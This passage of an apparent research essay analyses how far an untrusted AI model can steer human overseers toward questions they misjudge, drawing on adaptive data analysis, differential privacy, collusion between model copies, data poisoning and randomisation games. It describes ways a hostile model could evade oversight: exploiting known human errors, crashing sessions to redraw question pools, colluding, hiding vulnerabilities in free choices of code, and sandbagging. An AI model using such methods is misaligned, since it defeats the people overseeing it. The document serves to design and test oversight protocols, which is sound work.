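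If the first five binary digits of R leak to the model, it can narrow R down to a block of 32,768 numbers. If the bad questions are next to each other on the list, the model can then choose Y so that the shifted block covers all of them, and it succeeds with probability 1,024/32,768, or 3.1%. That is 32 times the original chance, the maximum the theorem allows for a 5-bit leak. A model that sees all of R succeeds every time.

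Alternatively, R could be a pool of *n* questions drawn at random from μ, from which the model picks one, as in the procedure described earlier. The question in any fixed slot is bad with probability at most ε, so by a union bound over the slots, the model's pick is bad with probability at most *n*ε, or 3.2% for 32 candidates. Here the model sees the whole secret, and its influence is small only because all it can do is choose one of the *n* questions. Counting the bits of a model's message in other procedures works for the same reason.

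R could also be a stored set of human judgments that the overseer reuses. This is the closest match to a dataset, but the theorems would then show only that the stored judgments represent human judgment in general. A representative sample would still include any systematic errors people make.

### A model that already knows the errors

In many real procedures the model writes the question, so q(R, Y) = Y. If it always writes the same question from the error set, that question carries no information about the overseer's coins or any other hidden quantity, so the max-information is zero. Yet the procedure asks a bad question every time. This violates no theorem, because a fixed message that names a bad question leads to the error set with probability 1, not ε as the premise requires.

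In data analysis the premise holds because the dataset is a fresh random sample, so the analyst has to learn about it before doing harm. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) describes an attack in which the analyst spends many rounds gathering information with queries that would each be very unlikely to mislead on a fresh sample. Once the answers have identified the sample with high probability, the analyst asks one final query that exploits it. Mechanisms that limit what each answer reveals can interrupt the information gathering.

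A model under human oversight may have learned which questions humans answer wrongly before the procedure begins. These questions stay much the same from day to day, and a model can learn about them from earlier training against human judges or from published research on human mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that shared weights, data and training may also make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people. Dividing the choice of questions among several copies of a model is therefore unlikely to help much.

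One possible reply is to treat the error set E itself as the secret. The overseer is uncertain about E and could suppose that each question has at most a probability ε of being in it. If the max-information between E and the model's question is at most *k* bits, the same theorem bounds the probability of a bad question by 2ᵏε. The bound is valid, but it requires a limit on everything the model has learned about human mistakes. That limit would have to be very low, because identifying a single bad question when one in a thousand is bad takes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits, and the model can then ask that question forever. It is hard to imagine how an overseer could show that a model trained on a large part of the internet has learned less than ten bits about where people go wrong.

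A bound that relies on secrecy is therefore useful only when trusted randomness helps build the question and the model cannot cancel out its effect. The density-ratio bound needs no secret, but it needs the same kind of procedure because the ratio has no limit if the model can write any question it likes.

### Why an average is not enough

Limits on the average departure from the baseline are often easier to obtain than limits on the largest departure. The most common average measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂(ν(x)/μ(x)) over questions x drawn from ν. A limit on the KL divergence gives much weaker protection against steering than a limit on the largest departure.

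Take ε = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and a KL divergence of 5 bits. Let *p* be the probability of a question from the error set. Sorting all questions into just two groups, the error set and the rest, cannot increase the divergence, so

p log₂(p/ε) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ 5.

The terms p log₂ p and (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) add up to at least −1, and the term that contains 1 − ε is never negative. This leaves p · log₂(1/ε) − 1 ≤ 5, so *p* is at most (5 + 1)/20, or 30%. Solving the inequality exactly gives 29.4%. A model can reach that figure by asking bad questions that often and otherwise drawing from the rest of the baseline. This makes each bad question about 300,000 times as likely as before, but the ordinary questions keep the average low. A 5-bit limit on the largest ratio would instead allow a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁵, or one in 32,768.

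The Rényi divergence of order 2 lies between these two. It is the logarithm of the average ratio rather than the average of the ratio's logarithm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limiting it to *k* bits keeps the probability of a bad question below √(2ᵏε). The table gives the highest probability that each kind of 5-bit limit allows.

| Quantity limited to 5 bits | ε = 0.001 | ε = 2⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
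| KL divergence | 60% | 29% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Max-divergence | 3.2% | 0.003% |

Block and Polyanskiy found a similar gap in how many random draws from μ are needed to pick one that looks as if it came from ν. If the density ratio is at most 32, about 96 draws are enough to keep the chance of failure to 5%. With only a limit on KL divergence, the number can grow exponentially in the divergence divided by the tolerated error. For 5 bits and a 5% error, that is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ draws, ignoring constants in the exponent. A limit on KL divergence therefore permits distributions that no one could produce by choosing among a practical number of random questions.

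Mutual information is an average of this kind too, and Rogers and colleagues proved a way to convert a limit on it into a limit on max-information. If two quantities have at most *m* bits of mutual information, then for any k > 0 their β-approximate max-information is at most *k*, where

β = (m + 0.54)/k.

Their proof separates the outcomes whose log-ratio exceeds *k* from the others. If these outcomes have total probability β, they contribute at least *k*β to the average. The others can lower the average by at most 0.54, so *k*β is at most *m* + 0.54.

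For steering, the conversion gives a bound of 2ᵏε + (m + 0.54)/k, and the overseer can choose the *k* that makes it smallest. With m = 5 and ε = 2⁻²⁰, the best *k* is about 15 and the bound is 40%. Reducing the second term, β, to 1% requires a *k* of 554, and the first term is then small only if the error share ε is below about 2⁻⁵⁶⁰. No experiment on human judges could show that the error share is that low. An average limit can therefore show that a model doesn't steer most of the time, but it can hardly ever show that steering is rare.

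### From rare wrong answers to correct verdicts

Even a strict limit on the density ratio guarantees only that few questions come from the error set. Whether the procedure then reaches the right verdict depends on how it uses the answers.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contains a theorem about verdicts. In its main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before any dialogue, the organizer writes a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organizer draws a requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check finds one with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies.

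The organizer may also ask follow-up questions that the model's answers suggest, as long as each round uses a random check with some probability λ fixed beforehand. Even if the model steers all the follow-ups so that they find nothing, each round still has at least a *c*λ/J chance of exposing a false claim, where *c* is a lower bound on the chance that the organizer carries out a check correctly. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/(1 − *c*λ/J). The organizer accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it at the first failed check. By the theorem, the organizer then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ. Acceptance requires many passed checks, more than 300 with J = 100 requirements, δ = 5%, *c* = 0.9 and a random check in every round (λ = 1).

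This theorem assumes that the organizer is reliable after every possible dialogue and for every response the model might give, which is a much stronger assumption than a small error share. Suppose the organizer always misjudges one of the 100 requirements and judges the rest correctly, for an error share of 1%. A model that knows which requirement the organizer misjudges can write a schedule whose only conflict violates it. The organizer will then never find the conflict, even though the checks are drawn at random and the model has no influence over the draw.

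This can be ruled out only if the questions that would expose a false claim outnumber the questions people get wrong. If a false schedule violates at least 10% of the requirements and the organizer misjudges at most 1% of them, checking one requirement at random has at least a 9% chance of finding a violation that the organizer recognises.

Steering can also undermine this by leading the human away from revealing questions instead of towards the error set. A limit on the density ratio does little to prevent that. Under a limit of 1 bit, the model can double the probability of half the questions and never let the human see the other half. Under 5 bits, it can avoid 31 out of every 32. An overseer who wants to catch false claims therefore also needs a lower limit on how often the procedure asks each question. Reserving a fixed share λ of rounds for random draws from the baseline provides one.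 With λ = 0.5, the organizer in the example still has at least a 4.5% chance per round of finding a violation, however the model steers the other rounds.

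## Do short messages and compressible transcripts keep steering small?

The random pool is one way to give a model limited influence over the questions. The overseer draws *n* questions from the baseline distribution μ, and the model picks one. With an error share of ε = 0.001 and a pool of 32, even a model that knows every human mistake can get a bad question asked only 3.15% of the time. Because the model can pick only from the pool, the procedure limits the density ratio, making no question more than *n* times as likely as it is under μ.

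This guarantee needs no secrecy, but the overseer has to control the draw. Suppose the model can crash a session, and the overseer responds by drawing a new pool of questions. After ten crashes, the model has seen 352 questions instead of 32, and its chance of getting a bad one asked rises to about 30%.

### Counting messages

A pick from 32 questions is a five-bit message, and the same reasoning covers other short messages. Suppose the overseer draws a random quantity R, the model sees it and replies with a *b*-bit message Y, and a trusted program computes the question q(R, Y). In the pool, R is the list of questions and Y is a position on it. Suppose also that for every fixed message *y*, the question q(R, y) is distributed as μ. Then

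Pr[q(R, Y) ∈ E] ≤ Σ Pr[q(R, y) ∈ E] ≤ 2ᵇε,

where the sum runs over all 2ᵇ messages. If the question asked is in the error set E, then at least one of the possible messages leads to E for this R, which gives the first inequality. Each term in the sum is at most ε, which gives the second. This is the union bound that Dwork and colleagues used for histories of outputs, with the overseer's random draw in place of the dataset. It holds however the model chooses its message.

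The bound can fail without the condition on fixed messages. For example, a program might draw a random question when the message is 0, and ask whether a summary of the day's work looks complete when the message is 1. If people get that second question wrong, a model can have it asked every time with a one-bit message, though with ε = 0.001 the formula would have put the risk at 0.2%. If each fixed message can make questions up to 2ᵃ times as likely as μ does, the risk is still at most 2ᵃ⁺ᵇε.

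Under the original condition, as in the example with the secret random number, a message of any length adds no risk if the model sends it before receiving any information about R. Similarly, a model that receives only *b* bits of information about R can send at most 2ᵇ different messages, however long they are. (If the model makes random choices, this limit holds for each fixed set of choices.) An overseer can therefore count either the bits about R that the model receives or the bits it sends, and use the smaller number.

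### Transcripts with few surprises

Researchers in adaptive data analysis usually count the bits that the analyst sees, and a long record sometimes contains very few. SparseValidate, a mechanism from the holdout paper by Dwork and colleagues, relies on this. The analyst develops classifiers on a training set and submits yes-or-no tests to the holdout set, such as whether a classifier's accuracy is at least five percentage points lower on the holdout set than on the training set. A yes is a warning of overfitting, and a careful analyst should rarely get one. The mechanism answers up to *m* tests but stops after a fixed number of yeses.

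With 1,000 tests and at most three yeses, the number of possible answer sequences is

1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 ≈ 1.67 × 10⁸.

A sequence of 1,000 yes-or-no answers that reports at most three problems takes about 27 bits to specify, compared with 1,000 bits for an unrestricted sequence. With a holdout of 10,000 points, the chance that the sample average is off by more than five percentage points is at most 4 × 10⁻²² for a query fixed in advance, and at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a query chosen after 27 bits of answers. If the mechanism also reports the size of each problem to the nearest percentage point, three reports add about 20 bits, and the chance is still below one in ten million.

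*Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer, 2022) generalizes this counting argument in a lemma. A transcript is the full record of queries and answers. A mechanism compresses transcripts to *b* bits if each deterministic analyst can produce at most 2ᵇ different transcripts across all datasets. Each transcript contains at most *m* queries, so the analyst has at most *m* · 2ᵇ possible queries, and this list is fixed before anyone draws the data. If each query on the list misleads with probability at most *p*, the chance that the analyst asks a misleading one is at most *p* · *m* · 2ᵇ. For the 1,000 tests above, this bound is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹.

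The lemma requires only that each query on the list rarely misleads by itself, so the data points need not be independent. This would be useful in oversight, where questions about the same project are often related. Transcripts are harder to compress when most answers are informative. In that case, Kontorovich and colleagues round the answers, but an answer rounded to the nearest percentage point still takes between six and seven bits. Ten such answers use up most of the 71 bits that 10,000 data points allow.

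Compression also helps when an analyst asks many queries in only a few rounds. Smith describes a mechanism whose expected error grows like √(r log(m)/n) for *m* queries in *r* rounds. Queries in a round may depend on answers from earlier rounds but not on each other. The example with the noise features has only two rounds, since the analyst asks about every feature before building the classifier.

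For a single question to a human, 27 bits are far too many for the bound 2ᵇε to be useful. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 167,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the risk below 1%, the error share ε would have to be less than about one in 17 billion.

The failure probability of 4 × 10⁻²² comes from averaging over 10,000 data points, and it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, reaching 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with 20,000 points. By contrast, testing people on more questions gives a better estimate of the error share ε but does not lower it, and asking more people the same question does not remove the biases they share. An analyst can therefore offset 27 bits by collecting more data, but an overseer cannot do this when relying on one answer.

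### Choosing among large batches

An overseer who asks many questions can get the exponential back. A random batch will contain some questions that people get wrong, but a large batch is very unlikely to contain many more than its share. With ε = 0.01, a batch of 20,000 independent draws from μ contains 200 bad questions on average. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for counts of independent events, the chance that it contains more than 400, or 2%, is at most

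e^(−200/3) ≈ e^(−66.7) ≈ 2⁻⁹⁶.

Suppose the model influences which batch the overseer uses, but the batch still consists of 20,000 independent draws for every fixed message. By the union bound, b bits of choice then multiply the risk by at most 2ᵇ. With 60 bits, the chance that people get more than 2% of the questions wrong is at most 2⁻³⁶, or about one in 70 billion.

For example, the overseer could work in 60 rounds, drawing two sets of 333 questions each time and letting the model pick one set. A model that knows every human mistake would always pick the set with more bad questions. On average, this would raise the share of bad questions from 1% to about 1.3%.

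For a batch of *N* questions and a model with *b* bits, the bound is 2ᵇ · e^(−εN/3). It becomes useless once *b* reaches about 0.48ε*N*, or roughly half a bit for every bad question the overseer expects. Doubling the batch from 20,000 to 40,000 questions raises this limit from 96 bits to 192.

This bound can be very loose because it counts the model's choices, not how much each one matters. Suppose the overseer draws 20,008 questions and lets the model delete any eight. The model has about 2⁹⁹ options, enough to make the bound useless, but deleting eight questions hardly changes the share of bad ones. If the model instead picks one of two random candidates for each of 20,000 questions, its choices amount to 20,000 bits, yet the density-ratio inequality still keeps each question's chance of being bad below 2%. Counting bits is therefore most useful when a few choices each affect many questions,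 while a limit on each question is better when many choices each affect only one.

The batch guarantee is also useful only to an overseer who can tolerate up to 400 wrong answers. An overseer estimating what share of a model's work is acceptable may be able to tolerate that many, because they shift the estimate by at most two percentage points.

### Choices that the count misses

When the model writes the question itself, the whole question counts as its message. The usual rough estimate is that English carries about one bit of information per character, so a 500-character question carries around 500 bits. Such estimates go back to Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next character of a text and concluded that uncertainty about it stops falling after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses language models to look for structure over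 longer distances. Such structure would make long texts more predictable and lower the estimate somewhat.

Both figures are for ordinary writing, but a hostile model can write unusual text. If it can use any sequence of 80 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, its message can carry over 1,000 bits.

Limiting the question's length does not solve this. "Is 91 prime?" is twelve characters long, but a fixed text is a fixed question, so the union bound does not apply, whatever its length.

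Rewording causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model picks one of 32 random questions and can phrase it in any of 1,000 acceptable ways, it has about 15 bits of choice instead of five. Even 15 bits understates the danger if some of those phrasings mislead people and are rare under μ. A trusted program should therefore copy the chosen question word for word.

Questions about a model's own work are harder to protect, because the work is part of what the person sees. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), UK AISI's alignment team points out that tasks often have many equally good solutions, so a model can earn nearly the highest possible reward while choosing among them to serve a hidden aim or pass on secret information. The team gives the example of a model hiding vulnerabilities across hundreds of lines of code by varying whitespace, comments or variable names, and expects the number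 of free bits to run into the thousands in practice.

A standard way to remove such freedom in theoretical computer science is to pick a random function that turns each solution into a string of *b* bits, and accept only solutions whose string is all zeros. About one solution in 2ᵇ passes. *Unexploitable search* rejects this method because no efficient algorithm can find a passing solution when *b* is large. Removing 20 bits by trial and error takes about a million attempts, and removing 1,000 bits is infeasible. A trusted program could instead strip out comments and standardise variable names, but it would leave the choices that affect what the code does.

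### Low-bandwidth overseers

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, proposed an earlier form of the same idea in *Universality and security amplification*. He was concerned about attacks, meaning messages that make a cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. He suggested that groups of people break each query into pieces so simple that no piece can contain an attack. A person who sees only such pieces became known as a low-bandwidth overseer.

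To define "simple", Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who generates queries at random from a distribution μ. The complexity of a query Q is log(1/μ(Q)), so rarer queries are more complex. For a distribution of queries, he uses the max-divergence from μ, which he describes as the bits of selection pressure needed to produce a query. He also suggests a smoothed version that allows for rare exceptions.

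The scheme requires that breaking up a query makes it simpler. Half the time, Christiano's imaginary person invents a random query and then picks one of the smaller queries that come up in answering it. A query such as "When did this event happen?" can come up in answering many different queries, so μ gives it a lot of weight. If each query leads to 16 smaller ones, a smaller query is guaranteed to be simpler than its source as long as the source has at most 1/32 of the total probability of all the queries that could have led to it. This means each smaller query has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. Christiano says this can't be the right definition of complexity and expects a better one.

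Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). A vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10⁸ two-word phrases, so a 27-bit limit is very restrictive. He thinks it would be easy to test 100 million random queries. Ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds would produce only about two million a year, but he expects that each attempt could yield many queries. Finding no attacks in such a test would give 95% confidence that fewer than three in 100 million queries are attacks. By the density-ratio inequality, this keeps the risk below 1% for up to 18 bits of selection, well short of 27.

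Ordinary mistakes are presumably far more common than attacks. Even if no short text could turn a person against their colleagues, that person may still misjudge one simple question in a thousand, so ten bits of selection, enough to pick one question from about a thousand, are already too many. If the set of possible questions is small enough, another remedy is for people to answer all of them in advance, check the answers carefully, and use the resulting lookup table as the overseer. At 30 seconds each, 10⁸ answers would take about 400 working years, which is expensive but possible.

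Restricting the overseer this much also reduces capability. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He discusses an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, of translating a sentence from French. Translators learn from many examples and often can't explain what they have learned, so they can't divide it into steps for others to follow. If nobody may look at the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of this, the group may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

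Christiano thinks such losses may be acceptable if the group can learn to use outside expertise, including human translators. But consulting an expert brings back some of the risk the restriction was meant to remove. He also leaves open whether enough people answering only simple queries could together work out arbitrarily difficult things. Reviewing AI research may be a hard case, because experienced researchers often sense that something is wrong with a result before they can say which part to check.

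## Can differential privacy and randomised selection cap a model's influence?

An overseer can also accept messages of any length but limit how much each one affects the choice of question. Differential privacy suits this because it bounds how much changing one input can change the probability of any output, whatever the input contains.

In adaptive data analysis, the inputs are data points, and differential privacy limits what the analyst can learn about them. An overseer could similarly use it to hide a random sample from the models. The overseer could instead treat the models' messages as the inputs and the question as the output. Privacy then means that changing one message changes the probability of any question by a factor of at most e^η. This bound holds even if nothing is secret and the messages aren't random.

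McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* applied this idea to auctions, where a bidder who can barely affect the outcome has little reason to lie. For steering, the guarantee limits only how much a hostile message can change the procedure's behaviour, so the procedure must already behave well without one. For example, a program that ignores all messages and always asks the same bad question is perfectly private. If harmless messages would lead to the error set with probability at most ε, replacing one of them with a hostile message raises this probability to at most e^η · ε.

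### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's main tool, the exponential mechanism, picks an option at random with odds that rise with its score. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally likely under μ, and ten models each give every question a score between 0 and 1. A trusted program adds up the scores for each question *x* to get a total q(x), then picks *x* with probability proportional to

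e^(η·q(x)/2).

Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gives a short proof that this is private. If one model changes its message, the total for any question moves by at most 1, so that question's weight changes by a factor of at most e^(η/2). To turn weights into probabilities, the program divides by their sum, which also changes by a factor of at most e^(η/2). In the worst case, one question's weight rises while the sum falls, and the two factors multiply to e^η. (If one model could move a total by up to Δ, the program would divide the exponent by Δ.)

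With η = 0.5, even unanimous support from ten models has a modest effect. If all ten give one question a score of 1 and every other question 0, its weight is e^2.5, or 12.2, while each of the others has a weight of 1. The program selects it 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% under μ.

The mechanism works much better with many participants. Roth also shows that, with probability at least 1 − β, the chosen option's total is within (2/η) · ln(N/β) of the highest total among N options. For 1,000 questions, η = 0.5 and β = 5%, that is about 40 points. A loss of 40 points is tolerable in an auction with thousands of bidders, but ten models can only produce totals between 0 and 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them. Adding options matters less, since a million questions would raise the bound only to about 67 points.

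### Collusion and copies

If several models collude, the privacy bound applies once for each message they change, so *g* colluding models can change the probability of a question by a factor of up to e^(gη). McSherry and Talwar call private mechanisms "automatically resilient to coalitions", but this bound loosens exponentially as the coalition grows. The table shows this for η = 0.5 and an error share of 0.001.

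| Colluding models | Largest factor | Bound on the chance of a bad question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 148 | 15% |
| 14 | 1,097 | none |

Copies of one model may collude without communicating. They have the same weights, so each may be able to predict what the others will do, and if one has learned to favour a certain kind of question, the rest probably have too. In its research agenda, UK AISI warns that overseers might become overconfident when an AI system supplies many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. Scores from ten copies could be such evidence, so it is safest to assume that *g* is the total number of copies.

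Another option is to treat everything the copies send as a single input. Something similar is done in federated learning, where many users train a shared model without handing over their data. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes privacy for each data record from privacy for each user, which covers all of a user's records at once. An overseer could likewise average the scores from all copies of a model and count the average as one message, so that a thousand copies would have no more influence than one.

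This requires knowing which models count as the same party. Models from different developers may also make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. A cautious overseer who groups them together may be left with only a few parties, and the exponential mechanism is not much use with so few.

### Evidence from data poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters part of a training set to corrupt the model that learns from it. The same mathematics applies to colluding messages, because in both cases the attacker controls some of the inputs to a private algorithm. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that to multiply the expected damage by τ, an attacker must alter at least (ln τ)/η training examples. With η = 0.5, an attacker would therefore need at least ten colluding messages to raise the chance of a bad question from 0.1%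 to 10%.

They also built attacks to test the protection. In a test with 317 training points and η = 0.1, altering ten points achieved far less than altering all of them. In another, they trained a private model with η = 1 to predict the quality of 1,598 wines. By altering 100 of the wines, about 6%, they moved its prediction for one of the worst wines towards the top rating. The theorem gives no useful guarantee against 100 altered wines, because it allows the damage to grow by a factor of e^100.

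The attacks generally fell short of the theoretical maximum. Ma and colleagues suggest that a proof tailored to a particular learning algorithm might give a tighter bound, or that their attacks were too weak. An overseer shouldn't count on a similar gap, because someone who poisons data can influence the trained model only indirectly, while a model in the exponential mechanism sets the scores itself. If it switches from scoring one question 0 and the rest 1 to scoring that question 1 and the rest 0, it raises the question's probability by almost the full factor of e^η.

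Approximate privacy, which allows an extra probability δ, gives weaker protection against groups of messages. Under the formula Xie and colleagues use, *g* messages multiply δ by (e^(gη) − 1)/(e^η − 1). With η = 0.5 and 14 messages, a δ of one in a million grows to about 0.17%, which is more than an error share of 0.1%. Xie and colleagues also found that stronger privacy always improved their bound on an attacker's damage, but too much of it made the trained model less accurate and so weakened their guarantees about its predictions. Similarly, with a very small η, the scores would hardly affect which question the program asks.

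*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) records the smallest δ for every value of η instead of a single (η, δ) pair. This gives tighter bounds when an attacker can interfere with several randomised steps, for example by tampering with both an image classifier's training and the picture it later classifies. An overseer with several selection steps could borrow the method, but would still need a limit on how much the attacker can alter.

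### A cap that survives collusion

If all the models may be colluding, a bound that depends on the size of the colluding group is a poor fit. But bounding steering requires a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, which limits how much the outcome can differ between any two sets of messages. A bound on steering only has to limit how much the outcome can differ from the baseline μ.

Let the models agree on a score s(x) between 0 and 1 for each question, in any way they like. A trusted program then picks question *x* with probability

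ν(x) = μ(x) · e^(c·s(x)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(c·s) over questions drawn from μ. For every question, e^(c·s(x)) lies between 1 and e^c, so the average Z does too. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−c) ≤ ν(x)/μ(x) ≤ e^c.

The density ratio is therefore at most e^c, so the chance of a bad question is at most e^c · ε, no matter who sets the scores.

The exponential mechanism with ten models and η = 0.5 is a special case, in which *s* is the average score and *c* = 2.5. Group privacy limits the influence of ten colluding models to a factor of 148, but this argument shows that they can make no question more than 12.2 times as likely as it is under μ. The larger figure compares the most hostile messages with equally strong messages in the opposite direction. The cap depends on fixing *c* in advance and dividing it among the models. If η stayed at 0.5 with 100 models, *c* would be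 25 and the cap would be too high to be useful.

The program can choose a question without listing them all. It draws one from μ, asks for its score s, keeps it with probability e^(c(s−1)), and otherwise draws again. With c = 2.5, this takes at most 12.2 draws on average. The cap holds even if the models change their scoring between draws, because the program always keeps a drawn question with a probability between e^(−c) and 1. A failure to answer has to count as a score of 0, or a model could veto questions by crashing.

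The lower limit, e^(−c), helps against a model that steers humans away from questions that would expose a false claim. If 10% of questions would do so, a hostile model can reduce their share to 0.9% with c = 2.5, but not to zero. Reserving half the rounds for random draws from μ would keep the share above 5%, so an overseer may want to use both the limit and the random draws.

### What the cap costs a truthful model

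Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions, each about one line of a program, and only one would expose a flaw. A truthful model gives that question a score of 1 and the others 0. With c = 2.5, its chance of being asked rises from 0.01% to 0.12%. Humans would have to answer about 570 questions for a 50% chance of reaching the flaw, compared with about 6,900 without the model's help.

An even chance on the first question would require e^c to be 9,999, which is 13.3 bits of influence. With that much influence, a hostile model could get a question from an error set of 0.1% asked 91% of the time. The program can't tell which models are hostile, so any limit on a hostile model's influence also applies to other models.

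Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, discuss a related drawback, which is that if no single report matters much, telling the truth is close to the best strategy, but so is any other report. One remedy is to make reports binding. In their auction, buyers who overstate what a product is worth to them may have to buy it for more than that worth. An overseer could similarly reward each model according to how accurate its scores prove on the questions that humans answer. This would encourage careful scoring, but because human answers would determine the reward, a model could also earn it by matching human mistakes.

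### Why private steps do not always chain

When an overseer uses privacy to hide a random sample, the difference between pure and approximate privacy matters more. For approximate privacy, Rogers and colleagues proved that the max-information between *n* independent data points and the output is of order

η²n + n√(δ/η),

apart from exceptions with a probability of about e^(−η²n) plus a term of order n√(δ/η). The constants are large. For 10,000 points, η = 0.05 and a negligible δ, those in the proof give a bound of roughly 2,000 bits, compared with 37 bits for pure privacy with β set to one in a million. The batch of 20,000 questions described earlier could absorb 37 bits, but not 2,000.

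The result also requires the data points to be independent, and Rogers and colleagues showed why with a pair of algorithms. The dataset is a string of *n* random bits. One algorithm divides all possible datasets into groups so that any two in the same group differ in many places. It then outputs a short label for the group that contains the real dataset.

A matching algorithm receives a label and finds the dataset closest to the real one in the group with that label. It adds noise to the distance between the two, releases the closest dataset if the noisy distance is small, and otherwise releases nothing. For any fixed label, this is approximately private. Changing one bit of the real dataset moves the distance by at most 1, which the noise hides. Such a change can affect which dataset is closest only if the real one lies roughly midway between two members of the group, and then the distance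 is so large that the algorithm almost never releases anything.

If the label is fixed in advance, a random dataset is very unlikely to be close to any member of the group, so the matching algorithm discloses at most one bit. But if the label comes from the sorting algorithm, the real dataset is itself a member, so the distance is zero and the matching algorithm releases the entire dataset with probability at least 1 − δ. For a dataset of a million bits, with η = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a label of under 20,000 bits is enough for this to happen.

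The same could happen to an overseer who first announces a topic that depends on a hidden sample, and then runs an approximately private selection on that sample. Each step might look safe, but together they could disclose the whole sample, and the models could then aim their messages at the error set. Adding up the bits is valid if the approximately private step comes first and the sample is independent, or if that step satisfies pure privacy. It is simpler to draw new random numbers for every step. Data analysts reuse data because collecting more is expensive, as is collecting human judgments, but new random numbers are easy to generate.

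Bounded reweighting avoids the problem because it does not rely on secrecy. If the models can make any topic at most e^(c₁) times as likely as under μ, and any question within a topic at most e^(c₂) times as likely, then no question becomes more than e^(c₁+c₂) times as likely overall, whatever the models have learned.

### Randomising among equally good answers

Reweighting needs a trusted program that can draw from μ. When a model writes the output itself, the overseer needs another way to make the choice random. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving propose training the model to randomise through a game. Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs as evil, and Alice then produces an output. If the classifier does not flag it, Alice wins. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged output that scores about as well.

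If Bob has unlimited computing power, his best strategy is to flag everything except one high-scoring output, which he picks at random. If Alice chooses some high-scoring outputs less often than others, Bob can leave one of those unflagged and win more often. In equilibrium, Alice therefore chooses all the high-scoring outputs equally often, so a hidden aim cannot influence her choice.

How safe this is depends on how many of the high-scoring outputs are bad. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, and conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs will be good. A commenter objected that being evil half the time is hardly a success. One of the authors replied that the game might still make it hard for a model to choose flaws that all serve the same hidden purpose, but doubted that the game could rule out individual backdoors in code.

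Reaching this equilibrium is probably intractable if Alice has to randomise over every variable name. Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to classifiers that a short prompt can describe, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables. They also note that Alice and Bob might collude if they share misaligned goals, which seems especially likely if both are copies of one model. UK AISI lists the whole problem as open, including how to restrict a model's free choices when it may deliberately underperform to make the overseer loosen the restriction.

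The same commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from how a human would continue its work, as measured by KL divergence. One of the authors answered that this could hold the model back to human ability and would need a steady supply of human samples. The proposal is closely related to bounded reweighting. Suppose training maximises the average score minus 1/c times the KL divergence from μ, measured with natural logarithms. Writing ν\* for the reweighted distribution, with probabilities μ(x) · e^(c·s(x))/Z, and substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives

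E[s] − KL(ν‖μ)/c = (ln Z − KL(ν‖ν\*))/c.

The right-hand side is largest when ν equals ν\*, so a perfectly trained model would obey the cap of e^c.

A model with other aims can depart from ν\* without losing much score. With c = 2.5, ε = 0.001 and equal scores for all questions, a model that asks bad questions 5% of the time loses only about 0.06 out of a maximum score of 1. Its rate of bad questions is 50 times the baseline, while a trusted program that did the sampling itself would have limited the rate to 12.2 times the baseline.

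## What happens when the same human judgments are reused over many rounds?

New random numbers cost almost nothing, but human judgments are expensive, so developers store and reuse them. Developers often use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an AI system's outputs. They then train an assistant to earn high predicted ratings, and may use stored judgments again to audit the assistant.

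Adaptive data analysis applies most literally here. The stored judgments, or labels, are the dataset. The population is the distribution of questions and the answers people would give. The analyst is whoever or whatever decides what to test next, such as a developer, a training algorithm or an untrusted model. A query's result is misleading if a system does well on the stored labels but would do worse on new questions from the same distribution, judged by the same kind of people.

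### How training picks up the accidents of a sample

Suppose people don't care whether an answer uses bullet points. Among 10,000 stored comparisons, the share that favours bullet points will still typically differ from 50% by about half a percentage point. Training repeatedly adjusts the reward model's weights to fit the labels better and measures the fit again. Smith notes that many such algorithms can be written as a sequence of queries for averages, each depending on earlier answers. Every step moves a little more information about the sample into the weights. As with the lucky features in Smith's example, many tiny chance deviations that favour the same labels can add up to a large false gain.

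The assistant learns about these accidents indirectly, because the scores it receives depend on the labels. Smith mentions Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's observation that entrants in machine learning competitions can do well on a leaderboard using only the scores it returns, without looking at the training data.

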